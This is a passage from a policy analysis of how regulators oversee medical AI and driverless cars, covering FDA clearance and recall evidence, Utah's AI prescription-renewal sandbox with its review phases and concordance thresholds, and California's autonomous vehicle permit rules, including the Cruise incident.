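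Problems in use were among the strongest signals of recall in Ren and colleagues' data. In these cases, staff used a device in a way its manufacturer had not expected, or did not use it as expected. Thirty-one devices had such a report, and manufacturers recalled 12 of them. Their estimated hazard of recall was 3.3 times that of other devices, though the interval runs from 0.97 to 10.7. Tests on stored scans could not have found these problems because they involve no users.

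Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety. Manufacturers start most of them voluntarily, and a recall can be a correction, such as new instructions, while the product stays in use. Lee and colleagues' count leaves out software updates that a company did not label as recalls. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors push these companies to launch too fast. An explanation at least as likely is that large companies sell more units, so more people can notice a fault. A bad program that few clinics bought may never be recalled, and the analysis did not adjust for how widely clinics used each device.

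AI errors are also hard to see. If software misses a tumour and the radiologist misses it too, neither has any reason to complain.

### Approving software changes in advance

Under the ordinary rules, a company whose update could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new clearance. Getting one for each update is slow when updates are frequent, and some companies may put off useful ones. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The company can then make the changes listed in the plan without a new application, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains. The plan lists the intended changes, sets out how the company will develop, test and release each one, and assesses their benefits and risks.

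A company might sell a program that flags possible bleeding on brain scans so that a radiologist reads those scans first. A plan could let the company retrain it on scans from more hospitals to reduce false alarms. The plan would specify the test data and a condition the new version must meet, such as catching at least as many bleeds as the old one. If the new version failed, the company could not release it under the plan. No plan could let the company turn the program into one that diagnoses bleeding without a radiologist, because that is a different intended use and needs its own application.

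This partly solves the problem that a changed system starts again with a record of zero cases. In place of that record, the company commits to a test before it knows the result. But the company runs the test itself, and the FDA does not check the result before the new version is used on patients. Like the original clearance, a test on stored scans can also miss problems that arise in use.

In June 2026 the FDA published an order classifying "Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software With Predetermined Change Control Plan", a type of device that has such a plan by definition. The classification had already applied since February 2023, according to the Federal Register's *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* (2026).

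### Certifying the developer instead of the product

The FDA also tried to keep up with fast-changing software by approving the companies that make it. In 2017 it chose nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Samsung, for its Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot. The agency would assess how a company built and monitored its software, including its record on patient safety, product quality and cybersecurity. A company that passed could release low-risk products without review and get a shorter review for riskier ones. In return, the company would collect data on how its products performed in use.

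The pilot ended in September 2022 and the FDA did not make it permanent. Under US law, the agency authorises a device based on evidence about the device itself rather than its maker's practices, so products in the pilot still had to meet the existing requirements. The FDA concluded that the model would need new legislation.

In October 2025, the consultancy Rubrum Advising petitioned the FDA for a narrower exemption on behalf of Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software. Four types of radiology AI would be exempt from 510(k) review under certain conditions, and manufacturers would assess the risks of their own devices and decide what monitoring was proportionate after release. According to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, the industry complained that the 510(k) process is burdensome and poorly suited to fast-changing AI, leaving the United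 States behind Europe. The Radiological Society of North America, whose members would use the products, opposed the exemption in a letter, calling it inadequate and potentially harmful (RSNA, 2026).

The FDA refused a 510(k) exemption for radiology AI on 1 April 2026. Its letter, as described in Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, contains the best evidence so far against certifying developers. The agency looked at every clearance over several years for one type of radiology AI and found that it had put each application on hold at some point, partly because of weaknesses in the performance testing or its results. Many of the companies already had a similar authorised product, so success with one product did not mean that a company would test the next one properly. The holds do not show that the devices were dangerous, but they show that reviewers regularly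 asked for better evidence than experienced companies had offered.

The petition had also argued that radiologists would readily notice if a program got worse. The FDA replied that on a screening mammogram, for example, a doctor often cannot tell whether an alert is correct without a biopsy.

The FDA is more willing to exempt other products. Early in 2026 it proposed exempting a list of moderate-risk (class II) devices from the 510(k) requirement, and AdvaMed (2026), the manufacturers' trade association, filed comments in April. On radiology AI, the agency's announcement log, *CDRH New* (2026), lists another Federal Register notice on 16 September under the same heading as the petition.

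### Should a clearance expire?

The argument for 510(k) is strongest for modest products. Software that sharpens an image or measures a heart chamber does not need a trial that follows patients for years, and requiring one would mostly keep out small companies. Abulibdeh and colleagues concede that software changes so fast that a trial may finish after the version it tested is obsolete. The argument weakens as software takes over more of the doctor's judgement, and it is weakest for implants. All six implantable AI devices in Siontis's sample came through 510(k), and manufacturers recalled two of them, though six devices are too few to estimate a recall rate.

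Lee and colleagues suggest requiring prospective tests before clearance or, failing that, issuing clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirming data. Tinglong Dai, one of the team, suggested to MedTech Dive that the FDA might revoke a clearance after five years if there is still no public clinical data or proof that the device works in practice. A clearance that can lapse keeps early access and gives the company a reason it now lacks to run the study.

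A five-year deadline is late, though, because the team estimates that about four fifths of the devices recalled within five years are first recalled by the end of the third year. A two-year deadline would protect more people, but a small company might not manage a good study in that time. The FDA would also face the difficulty of taking away a product people had come to rely on, which Malgieri and Pasquale saw with ChatGPT in Italy.

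Abulibdeh and colleagues propose collecting evidence in three steps, much as drug developers do. Before clearance, a company would test its software on varied stored data. Around the time of clearance, it would run a prospective study of at least 500 people in ordinary clinics. Afterwards, it would run a trial at several centres with at least 2,000 people, measuring patient outcomes. The 2,000 minimum is not based on a calculation. A trial of that size could detect a large fall in readmissions but would usually miss a small change in deaths. Abulibdeh and colleagues also don't specify which of the 1,600 devices matter enough to need the last step, so the cost objection stands.

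### More uncertainty before sale, more monitoring after

As of September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI, by Mesko's count. Such a system can give different answers to the same question and respond to almost anything a user types, so a company cannot test every possible input. On 18 August the agency published a discussion paper that outlines an approach based on how hospitals assess doctors, who qualify without first facing every kind of case. A device would first undergo benchmark tests of knowledge and safe behaviour, then "clinical confirmation" in realistic conditions, according to an FDA press release (2026). The strictness of the evaluation would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do.

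In the paper, the FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for more post-market monitoring (collecting evidence on a system in use). Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) lists the methods under consideration: repeating benchmarks periodically, having clinicians review sampled outputs, and watching for declining performance. The paper is not guidance and changes no rules. The agency asked for comments by 19 October. According to Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026), the approach would almost certainly need a change in the law, the same obstacle that stopped Pre-Cert.

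In the summer of 2026, the FDA began choosing companies for a smaller experiment, the TEMPO pilot for digital health devices. Under the pilot, the agency can choose not to enforce some premarket requirements while a company collects data on patients' results.

Any such exchange depends on monitoring that finds faults, and the recall data give reason to doubt current monitoring. In Ren and colleagues' study, 22 of the 43 devices recalled by their manufacturers had no matching report in either the American database or the European notices. The team searched by product name, so it may have missed some reports. If it didn't, neither source held a public warning for about half of the recalled devices.

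## Utah's AI prescribing pilots

Utah has already made a trade like the one the FDA is weighing. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies test products for a limited time and on agreed conditions when existing rules would otherwise block them. Its early agreements covered a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers and a tool that helps diagnose dental conditions, according to the National Law Review. Doctronic's AI began renewing prescriptions in January 2026. HealthDay reported that in October an app from the New York company Nolla Health began issuing new prescriptions for acne, making Utah the first state to let AI prescribe without a doctor writing the prescription.

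### What the state agrees not to enforce

Each pilot runs under a regulatory mitigation agreement, which Utah's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) defines as an agreement that lets a company use AI despite a law or rule that might otherwise prevent it. The agency that regulates the field must also sign, which for medicine is the Division of Professional Licensing. An applicant must show that it has the expertise and money to run the test, that it can monitor the risks, and that the potential benefits "may outweigh" them. This standard is lower than that of the FDA's De Novo route, which requires the probable benefits to outweigh the probable risks. The sandbox is meant to collect evidence that a De Novo applicant must have before applying.

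Utah allows only licensed professionals to prescribe, and software cannot hold a licence. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic, signed in October 2025, therefore includes a promise by the division not to act against the company for unlicensed practice when its AI renews a prescription within the agreed terms. The division also relaxed some telehealth rules, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to each patient. It promised not to discipline a physician who serves only as the named prescriber for a renewal and has no direct contact with the patient.

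That last promise fits poorly with what the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tells the public. Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, and the office's FAQ for patients describes the licensing standards for these physicians as "untouched". The standards still exist, but the agency that enforces them has agreed not to use them against a physician who merely lends a name.

Other laws still apply. An injured patient can sue, other state agencies can act, and Doctronic must obey privacy, cybersecurity and federal law. However, Doctronic's terms of service could have weakened the right to sue. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office found that the terms said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for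 claims about renewals. Its FAQ now says that companies in the sandbox may not broadly disclaim liability and must either carry malpractice insurance covering the AI or self-insure.

The office or Doctronic may end the agreement at any time for any reason, and the company's protection then stops. Ending this pilot should hurt patients less than Italy's blocking of ChatGPT and Replika hurt their users, because each renewal lasts at most 90 days and most patients, though not all, can go back to the doctor who wrote the original prescription. The office cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and the service might help them most.

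### The Doctronic agreement, stage by stage

A patient creates a free account, verifies their identity through an outside company, and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name on the label to the patient. It then checks Surescripts records of dispensed medicines and refers the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule. Next, the AI asks what the medicine is for and whether it still works, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. It may renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a medicine or change a dose.

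The system must refer complex or contradictory cases to a physician, and a patient can ask for one at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI issued the renewal and can send it to a Doctronic physician. Doctronic must tell patients how to complain to the state, and patients must acknowledge this notice before using the service. Its monthly reports to the office include the numbers of accepted and refused requests, complaints, and a random sample of cases with names removed. The company must report harm to patients only when it "becomes aware" of the harm, so a patient who has a bad reaction and goes to a hospital may never appear in the record.

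The original list had 192 entries, from vitamins to blood thinners. According to the memorandum, it excluded controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The claim about laboratory monitoring is doubtful, because in the same document the office proposed requiring blood tests for patients on two drugs on the list, apixaban, a blood thinner, and chlorthalidone, a blood pressure pill.

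The signed text has three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals directly and physicians review every decision afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, examine the referred cases every quarter, and review the whole system once a year.

Press accounts describe the review differently. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, describes prior review of 250 renewals in each drug class, followed by sampling of about 10%. It omits the phase-two review of all 1,000 patients. The 250 figure comes from the later amendment, which counts prescriptions, whereas the signed text counted patients. The unit matters because many patients return almost immediately for a second or third prescription, according to Doctronic co-founder Matt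 Pavelle.

Counting by group doesn't remove the pooling problem either. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes. If the state's groups follow those classes, the blood-thinner group contains five drugs, from aspirin to apixaban, and 250 clean renewals in that group could be mostly for aspirin.

The agreement specifies what Doctronic must measure but sets no numerical thresholds for passing. In phase one, the measures are the share of requests the AI approves, how often it agrees with physicians, and the share of renewals that reach the pharmacy without a technical failure. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and phase three adds patient satisfaction and speed. The office must approve the move to phase two, so reaching the count is not enough, but outsiders cannot check the office's decision against a standard fixed beforehand.

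Phase three would also be slow to expose rare errors. Suppose the AI issues 2,000 renewals a month, one in 1,000 contains a serious error, and physicians review 5% of them. A monthly sample of 100 would have about a 10% chance of including an error. Over a year, 24 patients would receive a wrong renewal, and reviewers would have a 30% chance of seeing none of them.

### Agreements with pass marks

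Later agreements do set numerical thresholds. Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants, must reach more than 98% agreement in its first 250 requests and more than 99% in the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Nolla must reach at least 95% agreement, and its AI must catch every "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy, severe acne or being under 18 that bars a patient from an automatic prescription.

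| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior review | First 250 patients; now 250 prescriptions per medication group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients, by two physicians |
| Retrospective review of every case | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
| Sampling afterwards | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |
| Required concordance | No number | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |
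| Other condition | None with a number | None with a number | No missed hard stops |

The sizes of Nolla's stages come from news reports, which give different figures. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, which draws on an interview with the company's chief medical adviser, puts the second stage at about 500 patients. The office's FAQ says the record must extend "across hundreds of cases", which is more than the first 100 patients would supply if each received one prescription.

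Acne is a sensible condition for such a test. The app scores photographs of the patient's face and chooses from eight creams and gels, and the company says the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The AI may not prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, a strong acne drug. Under the agreement, a severe adverse event, data breach or critical failure must be reported to regulators within 24 hours. The system then goes back a stage, and physicians again check every prescription in advance. Doctronic's agreement has no automatic return, so the office would have to order one.

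If Nolla's AI misses no hard stop in its first 100 patients, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 3% for the share of patients with a missed hard stop. But the AI can only miss a hard stop in patients who have a disqualifying condition. If ten of the 100 have one, the exact calculation, 1 − 0.05^(1/10), gives an upper limit of 26% for the share of such patients the AI would miss. Test cases with known hard stops could quickly narrow the range of possible miss rates. Nolla says it ran more than 10,000 cases before launch, and the office says outside auditors will stress-test the guardrails.

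Whether Nolla meets the concordance threshold depends on how the state counts agreement. Nolla reported more than 96% agreement with doctors in its internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. Two physicians review each early prescription. If each agreed with the AI 96% of the time and their disagreements were unrelated, both would agree with it in about 92% of cases (0.96 × 0.96), and Nolla would fail. It would probably pass if the state counted each physician's verdict separately.

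### What Doctronic's first results show

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of the Doctronic pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026). In the remaining 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. After a second physician reviewed those cases, at least one physician had accepted 97% of the recommended renewals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

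The 97% cannot be compared with a pass mark. Out of 100 recommended renewals, the first physician accepted 91. The second physician reviewed only the other 9 and accepted about 6, so the second review could only raise the figure. If the second physician had decided by coin toss, the figure would still have risen to 95.5% on average, enough to pass Nolla's mark.

One can estimate what a second look at every case would have found. If the two physicians are interchangeable and neither is influenced by the other's verdict, the order in which they see a case should make no difference. Cases that the first accepts and the second questions should then be as common as cases that the first questions and the second accepts, which make up 6 in 100. Of every 100 renewals, both physicians would accept 85, only one would accept 12, and neither would accept 3.

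| How agreement is counted | Share of recommended renewals | Nolla's 95% mark | Legion's 98% mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| First physician accepts | 91% | Fails | Fails |
| At least one of two accepts | 97% | Passes | Fails |
| Both accept (estimate) | 85% | Fails | Fails |

On the same assumptions, the two physicians would agree in 88 of the 100 cases. This fits the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, which reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. The finding is favourable to Doctronic but creates a problem for anyone who sets a concordance mark. If a second physician would agree with the first only 88% of the time, a competent doctor in the AI's place would fail a 95% mark. An AI could pass only if its cases were more clear-cut or its reviewers tended to accept whatever it recommended. Decisions about acne creams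 may well be more clear-cut than those about 190 medicines for chronic illness, but meeting a high mark doesn't show whether the software is good or the reviewers are deferential.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and, unlike the graders in the IDx-DR trial, they knew what the AI had recommended.

A company can also raise its concordance rate by referring every doubtful case, so that only easy ones count. Doctronic's AI does seem to have been cautious. Physicians judged 31% of its referrals unnecessary, which is about 9 of every 100 requests. Adam Oskowitz, the other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would help patients who now wait for a physician, but the AI would then approve harder cases, and the 91% might fall. The office welcomed the caution and said it was in no hurry for the company to reduce it.

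### Renewing without the full medical record

Physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If that information omitted a patient's failing kidneys, the physician would not know about them and could agree with the AI on a dangerous renewal.

Surescripts records what pharmacies dispensed, but does not reliably include test results, new diagnoses or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. In its May memorandum, the office considered changing nothing, and also considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's electronic health record or arrange a free telehealth visit. It chose instead to require the company to recommend one of these two steps and ask patients who refuse for their reasons.

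The office mainly argued that ordinary care often works with no more information. Pharmacists in Utah may give an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records, telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients they don't know, and clinics approve refills from a queue with little individual review. The office conceded that the comparison is incomplete, because a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them, and that missing records matter most in chronic illness, which Doctronic's service treats. But a compulsory rule would shut out patients who have no earlier provider.

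The office argued that a strict records requirement would add little safety, partly because physicians still review every renewal in phase one. That protection ends when a medication group leaves phase one, which strengthens the case for requiring records. The office could require the full record from that point on, with the telehealth visit as the alternative for people who have none.

### The call for suspension

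On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. It said it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at each refill, because a patient whose prescription is continued without review may stay on an outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed.

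The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the two agencies replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a physician still approved every renewal. They offered to share data and to consult the board on later proposals. The reply addressed the immediate danger well, since suspending phase one would have stopped renewals that doctors were already checking. It was weaker on the board's larger objection, to renewals without a doctor, which begin in phase two.

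Physicians' groups and consumer advocates pressed that point. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote in June that concordance rates alone do not establish that a tool is safe for independent use. It wanted independent evidence on whether the AI misses important problems, approves or refuses refills wrongly, or serves some groups of patients worse. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, backed the suspension and warned that busy reviewers could rubber-stamp the AI's decisions. It asked for records showing when clinicians override the AI. This request is easy to meet and useful, because if a reviewer almost never overrides the AI, either the system is excellent or the reviewer is not reading its decisions.

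Both groups also asked for better pre-deployment evidence. Doctronic's proposal relied on a study, co-written by its two co-founders, of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The study also tested a different task, since urgent care mostly concerns new complaints and the pilot concerns whether a long-standing medicine is still right. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Stanford health policy and law professor Michelle Mello also found the evidence limited but thought the guardrails meaningful, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted tool without facing the same scrutiny again.

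Several legal scholars argue that autonomous prescribing software is probably a medical device, which would put it under the FDA. Utah cannot waive federal law, and the office says its pilots do not affect the FDA's authority. The question is serious for Doctronic because its system is generative AI, and the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI by September 2026.

The main argument for the pilot is that it could make prescriptions easier to get. The office cites estimates that patients' failure to take their medicines contributes to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to obstacles in getting a prescription, such as cost and expired refills, so AI renewals could address only part of that share. *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026), from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that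 favours the sandbox, adds that a supervised test can show which steps in ordinary renewals protect patients and which merely delay them. This is plausible, but it requires data on patients' health, which Utah had barely begun to collect. About three months into the pilot, the office reported on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases.

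The same update reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated none of the disagreements between its physicians and the AI above "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside red team, which deliberately tried to make the system fail, found potential weaknesses to intentional misuse. The office judged that the guardrails made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops would prevent the release of controlled substances. The three months of renewals provided little evidence of how the AI would perform alone, because a doctor checked each one. The office's finding about typical users also provides little evidence about people trying to trick the system.

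### What changed after the dispute

Utah kept the pilot but tightened it. The office removed two drugs from Doctronic's list, flecainide (for irregular heartbeats) and butalbital (a barbiturate for headaches). For three drugs that prevent clots, it proposed that the AI ask about signs of bleeding before each refill and send any patient who reports one to a physician. It also proposed regular physician visits for patients on those drugs or on long-term prednisone, a steroid.

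The Medical Licensing Board now has a working group that reviews proposals with the office. Nolla met with the board before launching, and a physician the board chose will oversee the review of Nolla's prescriptions. Bill Hamilton, a board member who had signed the April letter, told Fox 13 that the working group does not mean blanket approval of AI pilots. Objections to AI practising medicine alone remain. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, said such AI should meet the standards set for humans, and he doubted that it could.

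The office announced two other agreements alongside Nolla's in October. August AI will renew existing prescriptions from a list of about 148 medicines, starting with lower-risk ones, and its system must also screen patients for suicidal thoughts. Expect Fitness offers physical therapy for pelvic floor disorders in women. Its AI assigns diagnosis codes from a questionnaire and drafts a home exercise plan, which a licensed therapist reviews in the first phase, according to Holland & Knight. Both companies need written approval before they reduce human oversight.

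New proposals will also go to outside evaluators, including the Coalition for Health AI and a Stanford research centre. The evaluators will assess a product's expected benefit, how it might fail, and what evidence would change their conclusion. The state still decides which companies to admit to the sandbox. Mark Sendak, who runs the evaluator Vega Health, is also on the state's list of healthcare AI advisers. His expertise is useful, but his advisory role makes him less independent of the sandbox than an auditor with no other role.

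An independent review of Doctronic's own data had begun by August 2026, when Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one after seven months. The agreement's first 12 months ended on 24 October, and Doctronic needed an extension from the office to continue under the agreement's protection.

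## California's permits for driverless cars

California counts miles to decide when an AI system may work with less supervision, much as Utah counts prescriptions. A company that wants to run driverless cars on California's roads needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which has regulated tests of these cars since 2014.

### Three permits and a licence to charge fares

The first permit lets a company test with a safety driver, who sits behind the wheel, watches the road and must be able to take over at once. The second lets it test with nobody in the driver's seat, while staff support the cars remotely. The third, for deployment, lets it sell the vehicles or carry people and goods for money. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* lets members of the public ride in test cars only free of charge.

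A robotaxi company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger carriers. The CPUC issues separate permits for free pilot rides and paid rides, and a company must first hold the matching DMV permit.

The DMV's 2018 rules required a company to certify that it had tested its vehicles and was satisfied they were safe, as PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018) reported. For years the DMV relied mostly on this certificate. Companies must still sign it, but since 28 April 2026 the DMV has also required more evidence.

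### The rules of April 2026

A light vehicle must now cover 50,000 miles in autonomous mode with a safety driver before the company can apply to test without one, and another 50,000 driverless miles before driverless deployment. Vehicles over 10,000 pounds must cover 500,000 miles in each phase, of which up to 400,000 may be driven in other states. California previously did not allow these heavy vehicles to operate autonomously. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill against heavy driverless trucks in 2023 (Mishra, Reuters, 2026). The Teamsters union has vowed to challenge the new rules in court.

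The company must drive its test miles throughout the "operational design domain", meaning the roads, hours, weather and other conditions in which it designed the system to work. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use. The safety case covers 14 topics, including likely hazards, testing, cybersecurity, remote operations and crash response. The California DMV may ask outside experts to evaluate it. The company must describe how its evidence supports the argument but does not have to submit all the evidence, which the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* calls potentially "highly technical and voluminous". The DMV also declined to prescribe one engineering standard, because no single standard covers all of automated driving.

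California's rules set a minimum mileage but no maximum crash rate. Before approving deployment, the DMV must be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", a phrase the rules don't define, as the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech points out. A robotaxi company therefore doesn't know what crash rate would lead the DMV to reject its application, and outsiders have no set rate against which to check the decision. IDx, by contrast, knew before its trial began how accurate its eye-screening program had to be.

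The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires new approval for seven kinds of change: a different level of automation, a new type of road, an increase in top speed of more than 15 miles per hour, new areas, new days or hours, the removal of a restriction such as "not in fog", and a new make or model of car. Each requires an updated safety case and, for light vehicles, at least 25,000 test miles.

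A company can replace the software that drives the car without a new application, provided the seven listed items stay the same, even though the test miles were driven with an older version. A decent argument for this is that requiring 25,000 miles of testing before every update would also delay safety fixes. California could have adopted a compromise like the FDA's change control plans, which set the test for new versions in advance.

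The new rules also give the state sanctions short of suspending a permit. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The notice carries no fine, but it gives the DMV a record it can act on. The department may now restrict a company's fleet size, operating area or hours, or order it to put a person back in the car.

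A remote assistant gives a driverless car guidance when its software cannot determine how to proceed, while a remote driver steers or brakes it. Remote drivers need a DMV permit, three years with a valid licence and a nearly clean driving record. Assistants need a valid licence. The company must train, assess and certify both groups for each type of task, but it designs the course and the assessment itself.

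San Francisco firefighters complained for months in 2023 about robotaxis blocking their engines. Companies must now answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. When officials close off an area, companies must order their cars out of it within two minutes. They must also train local police and fire crews to deal with the vehicles.

### What 100,000 miles can show

The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) uses the 3/*n* rule to estimate that an autonomous fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

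That is the easy case, in which no deaths occur. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, since (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

The benchmark has hardly changed. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, put the death rate at 1.10 per 100 million miles. Crashes are far more common than deaths, so their rate is easier to measure. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) counted 6.18 million police-reported crashes over 3,294 billion miles, or 1.9 per million miles.

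That second rate needs adjusting before anyone compares a fleet with it, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle and a fleet operator counts every crash that any of its cars is in. According to the National Safety Council, about 10.9 million vehicles were in those 6.18 million crashes, or 3.3 per million vehicle miles. Compared with the unadjusted rate, a fleet of average safety would look nearly twice as dangerous as the public.

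| | Deaths | Police-reported crashes, per vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Current US rate | 1.10 per 100 million miles | 3.3 per million miles |
| Expected in 100,000 miles at that rate | 0.0011 | 0.33 |
| Chance that a car three times worse has none in 100,000 miles | 99.7% | 37% |
| Upper limit on the rate after a clean 100,000 miles | 2,700 times the US rate | 9 times the US rate |
| Clean miles needed to show a rate no worse than the US one | 272 million | 0.9 million |

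Driving 100,000 miles without a crash therefore provides almost no evidence about the death rate and little about the rate of ordinary crashes. Half of those miles are also driven with a safety driver on board, so they measure the car and the driver together. The evidence for heavy trucks would be stronger. After a million miles without a crash, the upper limit on their crash rate would be about 3 per million miles, slightly below the average for all vehicles. But trucks will do much of their driving on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, so that average is too lenient a benchmark.

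The mileage requirement is still useful for catching frequent faults. If a car gets stuck or misreads a junction once every 10,000 miles on average, the chance that the fault never appears in 100,000 miles is less than one in 20,000. The miles also test things other than driving, such as whether remote staff answer in time and whether a fire crew can move a stalled car. The requirement keeps out companies that have barely tested, and it takes little time to meet. Ten cars driving 100 miles a day would finish a 50,000-mile phase in 50 days. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could never show before release whether the cars were safe, and that regulation should adapt as evidence accumulated. To adapt, regulators need reports of failures that happen after a company meets the requirement.

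### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

Cruise, a San Francisco company controlled by General Motors, completed every stage of California's permit process. The DMV let it test without a driver in October 2020 and deploy in September 2021. In June 2022 the CPUC let it charge fares at night in part of San Francisco. On 10 August 2023, over the city's objections, the CPUC allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge fares throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the company halved its fleet at the DMV's request. By then Cruise cars had driven millions of miles without a driver, many times the mileage the 2026 rules would require.

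On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in the city centre, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked hard, struck her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise staff met regulators the next day. By then more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to a review that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The staff at the meetings planned to play the full video without explaining it. Poor internet connections interrupted it in some meetings, and nobody told the officials what they had missed. The DMV later wrote in its order that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Cruise insisted at the time that it had shown everything.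 The DMV heard about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October.

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies that run automated driving systems to report crashes, with short deadlines for the serious ones. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA on this crash also left out the dragging.

On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits. It said the cars were not safe for public operation and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, its chief executive resigned, and it recalled 950 cars to change the software. In explaining the recall, the company estimated that a similar collision could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, there would have been at most a 1% chance of such a collision during a 100,000-mile test.

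In 2024 Cruise paid $112,500 to the CPUC and $1.5 million to NHTSA. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and it paid a $500,000 criminal fine. Losing its permits did Cruise far more damage than these penalties, which totaled about $2.1 million. In December General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money it would still take and the growing competition.

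Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials, and found no plan to deceive regulators. If that is right, the case is more worrying for a system built on disclosure than deliberate deception would be, because a company can leave regulators just as uninformed without intending to. The DMV had no evidence of its own and did not know that there was more to ask for.

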